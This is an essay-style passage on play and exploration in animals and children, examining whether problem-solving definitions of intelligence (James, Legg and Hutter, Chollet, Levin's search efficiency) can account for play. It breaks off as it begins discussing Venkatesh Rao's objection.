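# Play and exploration in cognition, and what problem-solving definitions of intelligence leave out

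## What play, exploration and goals are

Play is behaviour that an animal or person engages in for its own sake when there is nothing more urgent to do, as when a puppy wrestles with a litter-mate or a child spins a top. Exploration is behaviour that gathers information about a place, an object or the results of one's own actions. Both matter to the theory of intelligence because many definitions measure intelligence by success at reaching goals or solving problems, and a playing animal does not obviously do either. Play is also too common to ignore when defining intelligence. According to the ethologist Patrick Bateson (2014), in *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation*, it can take up a substantial part of the waking life of a young mammal or bird.

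Wild dolphins blow rings of bubbles from their blowholes and then swim through them. It is unclear what problem this solves, since the ring is not food and nothing obvious happens to a dolphin that misses it. Bateson also cites a bottlenose dolphin that blew bubbles under water to drive fish to the surface, where it could easily catch them. In that case, both the problem and the measure of success are clear. The ring-blowing dolphin may also be solving a problem, such as finding out how bubbles behave, or it may only be performing a feeding behaviour when no fish are around. Both views have serious defenders, and judging between them requires more precise definitions of "play", "exploration" and "goal".

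### Burghardt's five criteria

For a long time play had no workable definition. In 1947 the psychologist Harold Schlosberg concluded that since nobody could define play properly, it was hardly a manageable topic for experiments. Bruner, Jolly and Sylva (1976), in *Play*, a large anthology of research, concede that he had some grounds for this. Observers had to judge whether an animal seemed to be having fun, which is tolerably reliable for dogs but not for turtles.

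The ethologist Gordon Burghardt drew up five criteria for play, which he sets out in full in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (2010). An observer can confidently call a behaviour play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect. Researchers studying other species have adopted the criteria, and *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* describes the resulting definition as widely accepted.

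The behaviour must not be fully functional in the form or context in which the animal performs it, meaning that some part of it adds nothing to current survival. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington met this criterion when she grabbed old shoes and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. The dolphin that drove fish to the surface does not meet it. Behaviour that is not fully functional can still be useful. According to Burghardt, an infant learning to walk meets all five criteria, even though few activities are more useful in the long run.

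Play must also be at least one of spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable, rewarding or autotelic (done for its own sake). Young bottlenose dolphins toss, dribble and trap balls without food or praise from a trainer, and observers have described 37 types of play in them. Rough-toothed dolphins in a 1969 experiment also produced new movements, but they did so on command, and trainers rewarded them for each new one.

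The next criterion is form or timing. Play differs from the serious version of the same behaviour because the animal leaves out the final step, exaggerates, or performs the acts in a different order or earlier in life. Kittens pounce and wrestle as though fighting, but they bite softly and keep their claws in. A real fight does not meet this criterion, even between the same animals. Bruner and colleagues describe films of young baboons in East Africa in which one youngster sometimes missed the facial signal that invites play-fighting. A real fight then broke out, and the animals fought skilfully, so clumsiness cannot explain why they are gentler in play.

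To count as play, a behaviour must be repeated during at least part of the animal's life, though not in a rigid form. Young female chimpanzees carry sticks for anything from a minute to more than four hours, cradling them by hand, holding them in the mouth or tucking them between belly and thigh. They stop when they have infants of their own. An animal pacing in circles in a bare cage also repeats its behaviour, but the pacing hardly varies, so it doesn't meet this criterion.

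Finally, play must begin when the animal is fed, healthy and free from stress or strong competing drives, although mild boredom may encourage it. Wild meerkats played more when researchers gave them extra food. Some adult horses, by contrast, often start what looks like play but are, by other measures, the most chronically stressed animals in the study. Bateson interprets their behaviour as an outlet for frustrated aggression and does not count it as play.

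Burghardt summarises these criteria by defining play as repeated, incompletely functional behaviour that an animal starts voluntarily in a relaxed or low-stress setting. It is not always clear whether a behaviour meets them, even in the familiar case of a cat that seems to be playing with a mouse. In *Are These Cats Playing?*, Gajdoš Kmecová, Pet'ková and colleagues (2021) point out that hunger makes cats more ready to "play" with large prey such as rats, although hunger ought to suppress play. They discuss an older suggestion that the cat is hunting cautiously. On that account, the exaggerated leaps come from a conflict between attacking and avoiding a bite, and may keep the cat out of reach of the prey's teeth. If so, the behaviour fails two of the criteria, because it is functional and the cat is not relaxed. The criteria are also broad enough that Burghardt accepts gourmet cooking and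 doodling can qualify as play.

Researchers usually sort animal play into three kinds. Locomotor play is jumping, twisting, swinging or running; object play is carrying, dropping, biting or otherwise handling things; social play is mostly chasing and wrestling. These often occur together, as when two dogs race for a stick and end in a tug-of-war. But in cats, at least, social and object play differ in form and timing. Kittens arch their backs in social play but not in object play. Social play starts well before weaning, whereas object play increases sharply in the seventh week after birth, which suggests that the two are controlled differently.

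### Exploring an object and playing with it

Much of what looks like play with objects could be exploration, and for years psychologists used the two words almost interchangeably. Corinne Hutt tried to distinguish them in a 1966 study, which Bruner and colleagues reprint. She built a metal box with a lever on top and counters that recorded the lever's movements in four directions. She could cover or uncover the counters, and could set a bell to ring when a child moved the lever one way and a buzzer to sound when the child moved it another.

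Thirty nursery-school children aged three to five each had two sessions in a small room with five familiar toys. Each child then had six ten-minute sessions, 48 hours or a weekend apart, with the box added. Every ten seconds, an observer in the corner noted what the child was doing.

With the sound off, the children's interest in the box declined from session to session. With the sound on, they handled the lever more and more until about the fifth session. Hutt then separated time spent investigating, which meant looking at the box or handling it while looking at it, from everything else the children did with it. Investigation fell steadily from the first session to the last, with or without the visible counters. The increase that looked like growing curiosity came from the other activities, such as patting the lever repeatedly, sitting on the box, or running round the room with a toy truck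 and ringing the bell on each lap.

Children looked intent while investigating, with their eyes and hands on the same thing. While playing they relaxed, and might lean on the lever to keep the bell ringing while looking around the room. Hutt described an exploring child as asking "what does this object do?" and a playing child as asking "what can I do with this object?" On this account, exploration comes first, and play begins when the child feels that the object is known. If a child discovered a new property by chance during a game, the child investigated again. Play could also get in the way of learning, as it did for one boy who started a game early and never found the buzzer.

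The study was small and used only one toy, and its coding partly produced the result, since a child who was learning by ear while looking elsewhere would have counted as playing. Still, *Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* describes two later studies with a similar box that confirmed the sequence from exploration to play. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* draws nearly the same distinction: in exploration an animal finds out what it can do with an object, and in object play it manipulates those possibilities. Hutt thought the distinction was less clear in infants, whose investigation and play are hard to tell apart because almost everything is new to them.

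### Goals, motives and functions

In the dispute over play and intelligence, "goal" mostly means a state that a system returns to, or reaches by different routes, when something disturbs it. This doesn't require a conscious aim. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this sense, without needing to picture a warm room. If someone opens a window, the heating runs until the room is back at 20 degrees, and if they open two, it runs for longer.

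Animals provide examples that are nearly as clear. In *What Is An Instinct?*, the psychologist William James (1887) quotes the naturalist G. H. Schneider as saying that hens and ducks lay more eggs if someone keeps removing them. A duck that does not see enough eggs in the nest keeps laying, even after laying perhaps twice as many as she usually sits on. A full nest is her goal in the thermostat's sense, whether or not she has any idea of a brood.

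The children who investigated Hutt's box fit this definition well. They worked at the box until they knew it, stopped, and started again when they found a new property. Play fits less well, because no state of the box or the room would have finished the game with the truck and the bell. Hutt quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead's remark that for a child bouncing a ball, "stopping the action is the deprivation, not taking the ball away". Yet animals may regulate how much they play. Bateson reports that animals kept from playing play more when they next can, as though to make up the shortfall, and that rats will learn the correct choice in a maze when the reward is a chance to play. So an animal can have playing as a goal even if the play itself has no goal, and arguments about whether play is "goal-directed" often confuse the two claims.

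A worse mistake is to confuse motive with function. A behaviour's motive is what moves the animal to do it now, and its function is the benefit for which evolution kept it. James observes that hardly anyone at dinner thinks of utility, and that a man eats "because the food tastes good and makes him want more". The function of eating is still nourishment, and the diner's indifference to nourishment is not evidence against that.

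Wrestling may likewise make a kitten a better fighter even if the kitten wrestles only for the sake of wrestling, so evidence of such a benefit would not show that the kitten is trying to improve or that the fun is unimportant. James held that every instinctive act seems, to the animal performing it, worth doing for its own sake. On his account, a broody hen sits on eggs because they fascinate her, not as a means to chicks. If he is right, doing something for its own sake cannot by itself distinguish play from feeding or brooding, and the distinction has to depend largely on Burghardt's requirement that play be incompletely functional. That requirement concerns only present use and leaves open whether play brings a benefit later. Burghardt thinks that play has no single function and may in some cases have none.

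Bateson's view of play depends on the same distinction. He thinks that play is probably a mixed category, with forms that differ in their structure, their control and quite possibly their biological functions. Playfulness, however, may be a single motivational state, a positive mood in which an animal acts more spontaneously and flexibly. On this view, the mood stays the same when an animal switches between playing with a ball and playing with a companion. Bateson adds this mood as a sixth feature to mark off what he calls "playful play". An animal can look playful without being in this mood, as kittens sometimes do when they pounce on a sibling. Bateson noticed that they are sometimes tense just before the pounce, and that they scream, apparently in fright, if someone grabs them from behind at that moment.

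The proposal would explain why such different activities seem to belong together, but it is hard to test. Bateson grants that the mood does not always show in behaviour, so an observer has to infer it from the setting. Burghardt similarly left pleasure out of his one-sentence definition because nobody knows how to detect it in a turtle or a fish. If play is as varied as both of them believe, a finding about wrestling rats need not hold for dolphins playing with bubble rings, and there may be no single answer to what play is for.

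The field is divided among four positions. The problem-solving view defines intelligence as success at reaching goals, so play counts towards it only as far as it helps an animal reach them. Critics of this view regard play as a separate part of cognition, in which animals make up their own goals or have none, so scores for reaching given goals can't capture it. Others reply that exploration and much of play are problem solving, because the animal lacks information and acts to get it. The by-product view holds that play need not have a function of its own. The entry on play in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of dolphins, which blow bubbles to catch fish and may simply carry on when there are no fish.

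## Intelligence defined as problem solving

The problem-solving view starts from a test for the presence of mind. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), James compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings near a magnet fly to it and stick. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever and never go round its edge to get closer to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it. His end is fixed and he can take any number of paths to it, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or not by accident.

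James makes the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water stay trapped under an upturned jar. A frog that needs air and comes up under the jar will "restlessly explore the neighborhood" until it finds a way down and round the rim. The problem-solving view therefore includes exploration from the outset, but as a means to some other goal.

James concluded that an action shows mind when the animal pursues a future end and chooses the means. He offered this as a sign that mind is present, not as a scale of intelligence. Only such actions, he wrote, are "indubitable expressions of Mind". By that test, the child who rang Hutt's bell on every lap with a toy truck is a doubtful case. Many writers now credit James with the definition "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". His phrase in the passage on the frog is "the fixed end,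 the varying means", and Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe the longer sentence only as "attributed" to him.

Physiologists in James's time were already using the test on damaged animals. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, since a trigger mechanism would only have waved the right stump in the air (which also happens sometimes). Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could often still escape from under the jar. James cited these conclusions to show that everyone who argued about animal minds relied on the same test, without judging whether the conclusions were sound.

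### Search, reward and learning

In 1972 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put the idea into a form that programmers could use. They described solving a problem as a search through a problem space, which consists of the states a system can be in, the moves between them and the states that count as success. A lock with four numbered wheels has 10,000 states, each move turns one wheel, and one state opens it. A thief who tries combinations blindly may have to try all 10,000, while one who can hear each wheel click into place needs at most 40 tries, ten for each wheel. Adding a fifth wheel raises these maximums to 100,000 and 50.

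In their 1976 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon said that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), by the philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin, starts from this lecture.

A person can be very good at one lock and hopeless at everything else, so a general definition also has to cover many problems. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten psychologists' definitions, including "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", and looked for what they had in common. They arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this into mathematics:

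Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the intelligence of an agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, based on all its past observations, actions and rewards. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, again with some probability, and the rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

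K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answer 10, although a polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next.

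This weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the verbal definition as similar to many others but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the formula. Different weights could change which of two agents scores higher. The measure is also hard to apply, since no program can compute K for every environment and real tests can only approximate the measure. Neither objection matters much for play, because an agent still needs rewards to have a score under any weighting.

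Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain a task to a dog, or to an unfamiliar machine, and has to guide it with something like food. They admit that this mixes two abilities, solving the task and finding out what the task is. They also write that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence".

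Exploration counts in their formula if it increases total reward. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round, and another that spends 80 rounds trying things out for an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round after that. The explorer trails 36 to 90 after 100 rounds but leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. An agent that never explored would do badly in most unfamiliar environments, so a high score requires a good deal of curiosity, or something that works like it.

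Play is harder to fit into this definition. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that always gives the highest reward, whatever the agent does. Every agent gets the same score there, even one that does nothing. If reward means food and safety, a fed and safe kitten is close to this position. Being fed and safe is also one of Burghardt's conditions for play. The formula therefore distinguishes least between animals when they are fed and safe, which is when they play most.

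The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter had remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system already knew (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The ARC-AGI tests of AI systems, up to ARC-AGI-3, grew out of this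 idea.

The definition fits a young animal better than one based on finished skill, since a kitten has few skills but learns fast. But if hours of play count as experience, and two kittens become equally good hunters, the one that played more scores lower because it used its experience less efficiently. The extra play improves its score only if it also brings skill at some other task that the tester has included. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker raises a more general objection, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

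### Putting barriers in front of cells

Levin and several colleagues have applied James's test to systems with no brain. An experimenter proposes a space the system might be moving through and a state it tends toward, then puts a barrier in the way and sees whether the system reaches that state by another route. The space can be physical or abstract. An embryo, for example, moves through a space of body shapes as it grows, where each point is a possible anatomy.

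James used bodily development as an example of something useful that most people assume is automatic. But he also reported that physiologists would not credit a frog's spinal cord with intelligence until they had altered the machinery and still got the same result. Levin argues that biologists can do the same with development, and that they often get the same result. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of the newt's kidney tubule, which in cross-section is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, and fewer of them make up a tubule of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself and leaves a hollow in the middle. Cells normally build the tubule by signalling to each other, and the giant cell builds the same structure by bending its internal skeleton.

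Levin's best-known case is the tadpole with a scrambled face. A tadpole has to rearrange its face to become a frog. *Bioelectric networks* (2023) describes how displaced organs take unusual paths, over different distances, and still produce a largely normal frog face. If each organ moved a set distance in a set direction, the displaced ones would end up in the wrong places. Levin interprets this recovery as navigation to the right region of the space of shapes from many starting points, past places where a less competent system would get stuck, as the iron filings do against James's card.

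Tadpoles with deformed faces do not always recover. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared two drugs that deform the faces of frog embryos. Tadpoles exposed to thioridazine had misshapen eyes and jaws when they began to feed. Later, but before metamorphosis, their eye shape and mouth angle no longer differed from those of untreated tadpoles, though some jaw cartilage remained slightly abnormal. In tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, the defects persisted or grew worse. Their eyes were normally shaped at first but later became abnormal, and one jaw cartilage got worse in every animal.

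This is good for the barrier test in one respect, because a test that every system passed would be useless. But the meaning of a failure is less clear. Ivermectin may have blocked every route to a normal face, damaged the tissues that would have moved, or changed the shape they tend toward. Flatworms provide some evidence that a goal of this kind can change. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe worms in which experimenters had altered the voltage pattern. The worms looked normal and had one head, but when cut they grew back with two, and did so again each time they were cut.

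### Search efficiency

Sceptics complain that words such as "memory" and "decision" turn into metaphors when biologists use them of cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin's answer is to measure something that doesn't depend on those words. They extend Newell and Simon's problem space by listing three further items explicitly: the moves that are physically impossible, the scale on which some states are better than others, and the number of steps ahead over which the system can predict. They then compare the organism with a random searcher in the same space:

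search efficiency = log₁₀ (expected cost of random search ÷ expected cost of the organism's search)

Effort can be measured in time, energy or steps. If the random searcher needs 200 times as much effort as an organism to find the goal, the organism's search efficiency is log₁₀ 200, or about 2.3. Each additional point means another tenfold reduction in effort. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. Both searchers must have the same moves available, and each move must take the same effort for both, since handicapping the random searcher would inflate the organism's score.

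Their first example is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling towards the source of a chemical signal about 100 micrometres (ten cell lengths) away. They estimate how long a random search would take by squaring the distance and dividing by a measured rate of undirected movement, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The result is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, or roughly four to five and a half hours. They assume the real journey takes about 100 seconds, which makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times faster than a random search and gives it a search efficiency of 2.18 to 2.30. They note that another common formula for the random walk would halve its duration and lower the efficiency to between 1.88 and 2.00.

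The 100 seconds seems too short. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the cell puts out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If it advances one protrusion at a time, it takes about 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, and the search efficiency falls to around 1.5 or 1.6. That is still well above chance, so the conclusion holds in this case.

The flatworm result is much larger and much less certain. When experimenters keep *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride, most of the worms lose their heads within three days. By day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate the barium. About 2,700 genes, roughly 2% of the total, change their activity in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of these, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every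 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, whereas the worms took 3.2 million, so the search efficiency is about 21.

They call this a minimal bound because they left out most of the genome and gave the random searcher 100,000 cells working in parallel. But the figure depends on the assumption that ten genes have to change and that only one combination works. If three genes were enough, there would be about 3.3 billion combinations, and the same calculation would give a search efficiency of about 3. If ten were necessary but one combination in a million worked, it would be about 15. Nobody knows how many combinations would save the worm, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the worm's response is not a blind search than that its search efficiency is 21.

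The two results come from different spaces, one of positions and one of gene combinations, so they also don't show that a flatworm is 19 orders of magnitude more intelligent than an amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the choice of space can shift the value by orders of magnitude. They give the example of a small piece of brain tissue, which could be described by its synapses, its firing rates or its sequences of spikes. They see it as an advantage of the measure that researchers have to state which description they are using.

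### Scoring an animal at play

For the dolphin that blows a bubble ring and swims through it, we can easily list the states (positions of the dolphin and the ring) and the moves (blow, turn, dive), and each move takes some energy. But the formula also requires a set of states that count as success. Without that set, the energy needed to reach success is undefined for both the dolphin and a random swimmer, and so is the ratio. This is different from a score of 0, which would mean that the dolphin had performed at chance.

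Suppose an observer decides that the dolphin's target is to pass through the ring before it breaks up, and the dolphin does this in 5 seconds while a random swimmer would need 5,000. The search efficiency is then 3. If the observer decides instead that the target is a fish, the same behavior might do worse than random swimming and get a negative score.

James's test can help an experimenter choose between targets, so the choice need not be arbitrary. If the experimenter burst the rings and the dolphin kept blowing new ones until it had swum through one, swimming through a ring would plausibly be a goal. The measure could then apply to some play, but not to open-ended games like the one with the truck and the bell. An experimenter could also calculate a search efficiency for Bateson's rats in the maze they learned for a chance to play, but this would not measure the play that followed.

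Setting the target with rewards, as Legg and Hutter do, does not help either. If a trainer gives a dolphin a fish for each bubble ring it blows, the dolphin has a clear task and a score, but its behavior may no longer be play by Burghardt's criteria, because blowing a ring now gets it fed.

Researchers who use problem-solving definitions have reasons to accept this limit, chiefly that experiments can show a claim about a goal to be wrong. For example, experimenters can test Levin's claim that tissues tend towards a normal frog face by displacing the organs and seeing whether a normal face still forms. If an animal is said to be acting intelligently without a goal, experimenters have nothing comparable to disturb. Chis-Ciure and Levin say they concentrate on problem solving because it can now be studied experimentally, and they treat any goal an observer proposes as a hypothesis to keep only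 if it leads to new discoveries.

Researchers also define intelligence as problem solving because it helps them compare species. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo (2022) argues that a scientific notion of intelligence should rest on behaviour, so that it does not favour one species, origin or kind of mechanism. He finds that most existing definitions mention at least one of generality, flexibility, pursuit of goals and learning from experience, and considers the pursuit of goals the most basic. An amoeba, a crow and a robot can all reach a state by a new route when the old one is blocked. It is much harder to tell whether an amoeba can play, so a definition that depended on play would be of little use for comparing an amoeba with a crow.

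A definition can also be useful without covering everything that the ordinary word covers. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) judges six definitions by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for turning an everyday word into a scientific term. The new term should resemble the old one but also be exact, simple and fruitful, and Chen treats testability as one sign of fruitfulness. Carnap's example was "fish", which in everyday speech once included whales. Zoologists excluded whales and gained a better concept. A defender of the problem-solving view can likewise argue that play is real and interesting but belongs under a different concept.

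However, Carnap required that the new term still be usable in most of the cases where people used the old one, and it is debatable whether a concept of intelligence without play meets that condition for young mammals and birds. Chen prefers a different definition, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. Pezzulo and Levin keep James's definition but widen it, because organisms also set themselves new goals and find new problems. Search efficiency cannot measure that ability, because it is calculated only once the goal is given. Levin has acknowledged that the problem-solving approach leaves out play.

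## The case that play is a separate part of cognition

Levin has conceded that the approach he takes from James is incomplete. In a round-table discussion on his podcast, he said that efforts to recognise unfamiliar kinds of intelligence had, for practical reasons, focused entirely on goal-directed skills, which are "only one half of the equation". The other half, he said, is exploration and play, or "just messing around to see what happens". The recording, Thoughtforms Life's *Platonic Space discussion 3*, was online by February 2026.

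The concession matters because it comes from someone who has built a research programme on goals. But it is a remark with no argument to support it, and "half" is not based on a measurement. An animal that messes around to see what happens also seems to want to know what happens, so a defender of the problem-solving view can reply that its goal is information.

Another participant was unhappy with the concept of play because it implies that animals are otherwise working hard at something. A bacterium close to starvation has to tumble at the right moments or die, but someone who dances a little while skinning a carcass is no less likely to survive. If a lot of ordinary behaviour is so loosely constrained by survival, then cognition without a goal includes much more than play, and it is harder to say what makes play special.

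Philosophers and psychologists have been more specific about what goal-based definitions of intelligence leave out. They point out that players make things hard for themselves and invent their own goals, and that some people enjoy thinking whether or not it helps them achieve a goal.

### Needless obstacles

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga set play apart from ordinary life in *Homo Ludens* (1938). He described play as a free activity that brings no material profit, absorbs the player completely, and follows its own rules within its own limits of time and space. Later writers called this space the "magic circle", borrowing one of his phrases. He noticed that people forgive a cheat more readily than a spoilsport, because the cheat pretends to follow the rules while the spoilsport destroys the game. He also complained that biological explanations of play all assumed it must serve something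 other than play. But a chess player inside the magic circle is still solving a problem, so play can be separate from ordinary life without being separate from problem solving.

The philosopher Bernard Suits came closer to an argument for that in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game, he thought, has a target that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a runner past a line. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, like carrying the ball or cutting across the infield. Players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. Applied to intelligence, the argument goes like this:

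1. Someone who wants a result, and nothing else, takes the cheapest way to it.
2. A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but she refuses to.
3. So the ball in the hole is not all that she wants, and a score for how cheaply she gets it there does not measure what she is doing.

If a helpful bystander drops the ball into the hole for her, she takes it out and plays the shot.

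Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether young children also choose unnecessary obstacles when they play. They knew of no earlier experiment on this. They recruited 38 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum and gave each child something to fetch in each of two adjacent rooms. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, the highest of them within reach only if a child jumped. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. The experimenter presented one task as a game and the other as an errand, for which she said she needed the pencil or the stickers. The order varied from child to child. Parents stayed out of sight, and the experimenter either waited outside or looked down at some paperwork.

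On the errand, 31 of the 38 children took the easy way, and in the game 25 of the 38 took a harder one. The difference was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children on the errand went straight to the box, but 12 of the 19 in the game did not, and nearly all of those 12 followed the spiral. With the pencils, 7 of 19 children reached for the wall on the errand and 13 of 19 did in the game, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Some children added difficulties that nobody had planned. One walked the spiral backwards, and another used the first pencil to swat at a second.

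Children may be more efficient when they are helping someone else, so Chu and Schulz ran another experiment in which the useful task was for the child's own benefit. The child needed a ball to roll down a ramp, and it was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a shelf of twelve drawers. A child who starts with the single drawer has to open 4.25 drawers on average to find the ball, compared with 9.75 for a child who starts with the shelf. In a second version, the child looked for a button that played music, on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight.

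Forty children aged four and five took part, and another 40 in a replication. When they needed the ball or the music, only 9 in the first group and 10 in the second began with the larger set. The experimenter then proposed a game of hide-and-seek with the other materials and asked where they would like to play. This time, 24 in the first group and 30 in the second chose the larger set. Most of those children could say, before they started looking, that the smaller set would have been easier.

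This experiment is weaker than the one with the spiral. In the first group, 24 out of 40 is not reliably different from chance. The game always came after the useful search, and the questions were not equivalent, since one was about where the ball might be and the other was about where the child wanted to play. Hide-and-seek with only one drawer also barely counts as a game. The contrast did not appear in 29 three-year-olds either. Most of them chose the larger set in both cases, and only 12 of the 29 could say which was easier.

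In both experiments the experimenter also used the word "play", so the children may have been showing what they thought the word meant. They do seem to connect it with wasted effort. In a separate test, 24 children aged three to six saw pairs of characters doing the same thing, one of them less efficiently. In a lift, for example, one character pressed a single button and the other pressed all fifteen. When asked who was playing, 23 of the children picked the wasteful character in at least two of the three stories. Chu and Schulz suspect that children told to do anything they liked would also have set themselves goals that took extra effort, but they did not test this.

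The best reply to Suits's argument is to define the problem by the goal the player has actually chosen. The golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, in as few strokes as possible. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's problem space, moves that break the rules of golf can be ruled out along with physically impossible ones. The random searcher then also has to use a club, and a competent golfer's search efficiency will be very high.

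Chu and Schulz also provide evidence for this reply. All 13 children who went for a pencil on the wall while playing reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Of the 22 children who chose the eight-button toy for the game and did not find the music at the first press, 18 went round the buttons in order. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning that the children changed the costs and rewards and then acted efficiently given the change. None of these was a demanding test of efficiency, since most people reach straight up for something above them and the spiral was marked on the carpet. But children who were just fooling around would probably have wandered more.

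A lazy version of the reply can't be refuted. Any movement is the most efficient way of making exactly that movement, so if a child walks backwards, one can always say that walking backwards was the goal. To give the reply any content, one must name a goal that predicts what the child will do next, or what the child will do if something interferes. Chu and Schulz acknowledge that they had no direct access to what the children wanted. A child who had privately decided to open every other drawer would have looked inefficient to them.

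An experimenter could give children the stickers halfway round the spiral and see who still finishes the lap. One child did something similar unprompted. The child took the stickers, put them back in the box and set off again, completing five rounds. This child's goal was clearly not to get the stickers or to complete a single lap. A better guess is that the goal was to go round, although that doesn't predict that the child would stop at five.

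So I would not accept Suits's argument as proof that play lies outside problem solving.

It does show that an observer has to find out what the player is trying to do, and that a tester who assumes the obvious goal in advance will often score the wrong thing.

### Where the goals come from

Counting the player's chosen goal leaves open how the player came to choose it. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, point out that people often pursue peculiar goals that seem remote from any practical end, even from learning something. An argument against problem-solving definitions follows from this:

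1. Players make up goals that nobody set them and that meet no need they already have.
2. A problem-solving definition measures how well a system reaches a goal once the goal is given.
3. So the definition leaves out making up the goal, although that takes thought and people can do it well or badly.

Chu and colleagues think that even a foolish or unachievable goal is useful because it structures a person's thinking. Suppose a child decides to cross the dining room without touching the floor. The chairs and the distance the child can jump now matter, and the child can tell a good plan from a bad one. Other people can then adopt the plan without sharing the original reason for it, and they argue that odd goals help to drive cultural change in this way. A speaker on Levin's podcast made a similar point about mathematics, citing David Mumford's idea that geometry came from taking the idea of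 space and exploring it in all its variations.

Some direct evidence supports the first premise. *Explore, Exploit, Create* describes a free-play experiment in which 140 adults and 19 children invented many different goals and went to some trouble to reach them, with no outside reward. The children were few and ranged from three to eight years old, so the result is mainly about adults.

A defender of the problem-solving view can reply that inventing a goal is also a search, through a space of possible goals. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) presents a working model of this idea. The researchers asked people to make up single-player games with a score, and translated each game into a short program that rewards the player's actions. Their model then wrote new game programs. Human judges could not tell the model's games from human ones, as long as the model's games came from regions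 of the program space where human games already lay. The model's internal scores also predicted which games people would find more fun.

This work shows that science can say something about where goals come from, but it helps problem-solving definitions of intelligence less. A search through possible goals needs its own criterion for success, just as a search for a ball does, and here the criterion was similarity to games people had already invented. Anyone who wants to score the invention of goals still has to say what makes one goal better than another.

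Perhaps our goals ultimately come from the body. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* presents a theory that the brain acts to reduce the mismatch between the bodily states it expects and those it senses. Goals form a hierarchy, with keeping the body in working order at its base, but higher goals can steer behaviour without the lower ones, so a person may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry. On this theory, explaining why someone has a goal eventually leads back to a need that nobody chose.

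This explanation works well for restaurants, but it is hard to see which bodily need would make a child walk round a spiral five times. The more independent higher goals are of the needs beneath them, the less those needs can explain why a person picked one goal over another. The argument from invented goals therefore succeeds against defining intelligence as search efficiency, and Pezzulo and Levin in effect accept it with their wider definition.

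### Thinking for its own sake

The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2017), in *Intelligence Reconsidered*, starts with a story, possibly invented, about a champion sprinter who ran fast because running was tiring and he wanted to get it over with. It is funny because great runners presumably enjoy running. Rao thinks that most definitions of intelligence treat thinking the way this sprinter treated running. The objection can be set out as follows:

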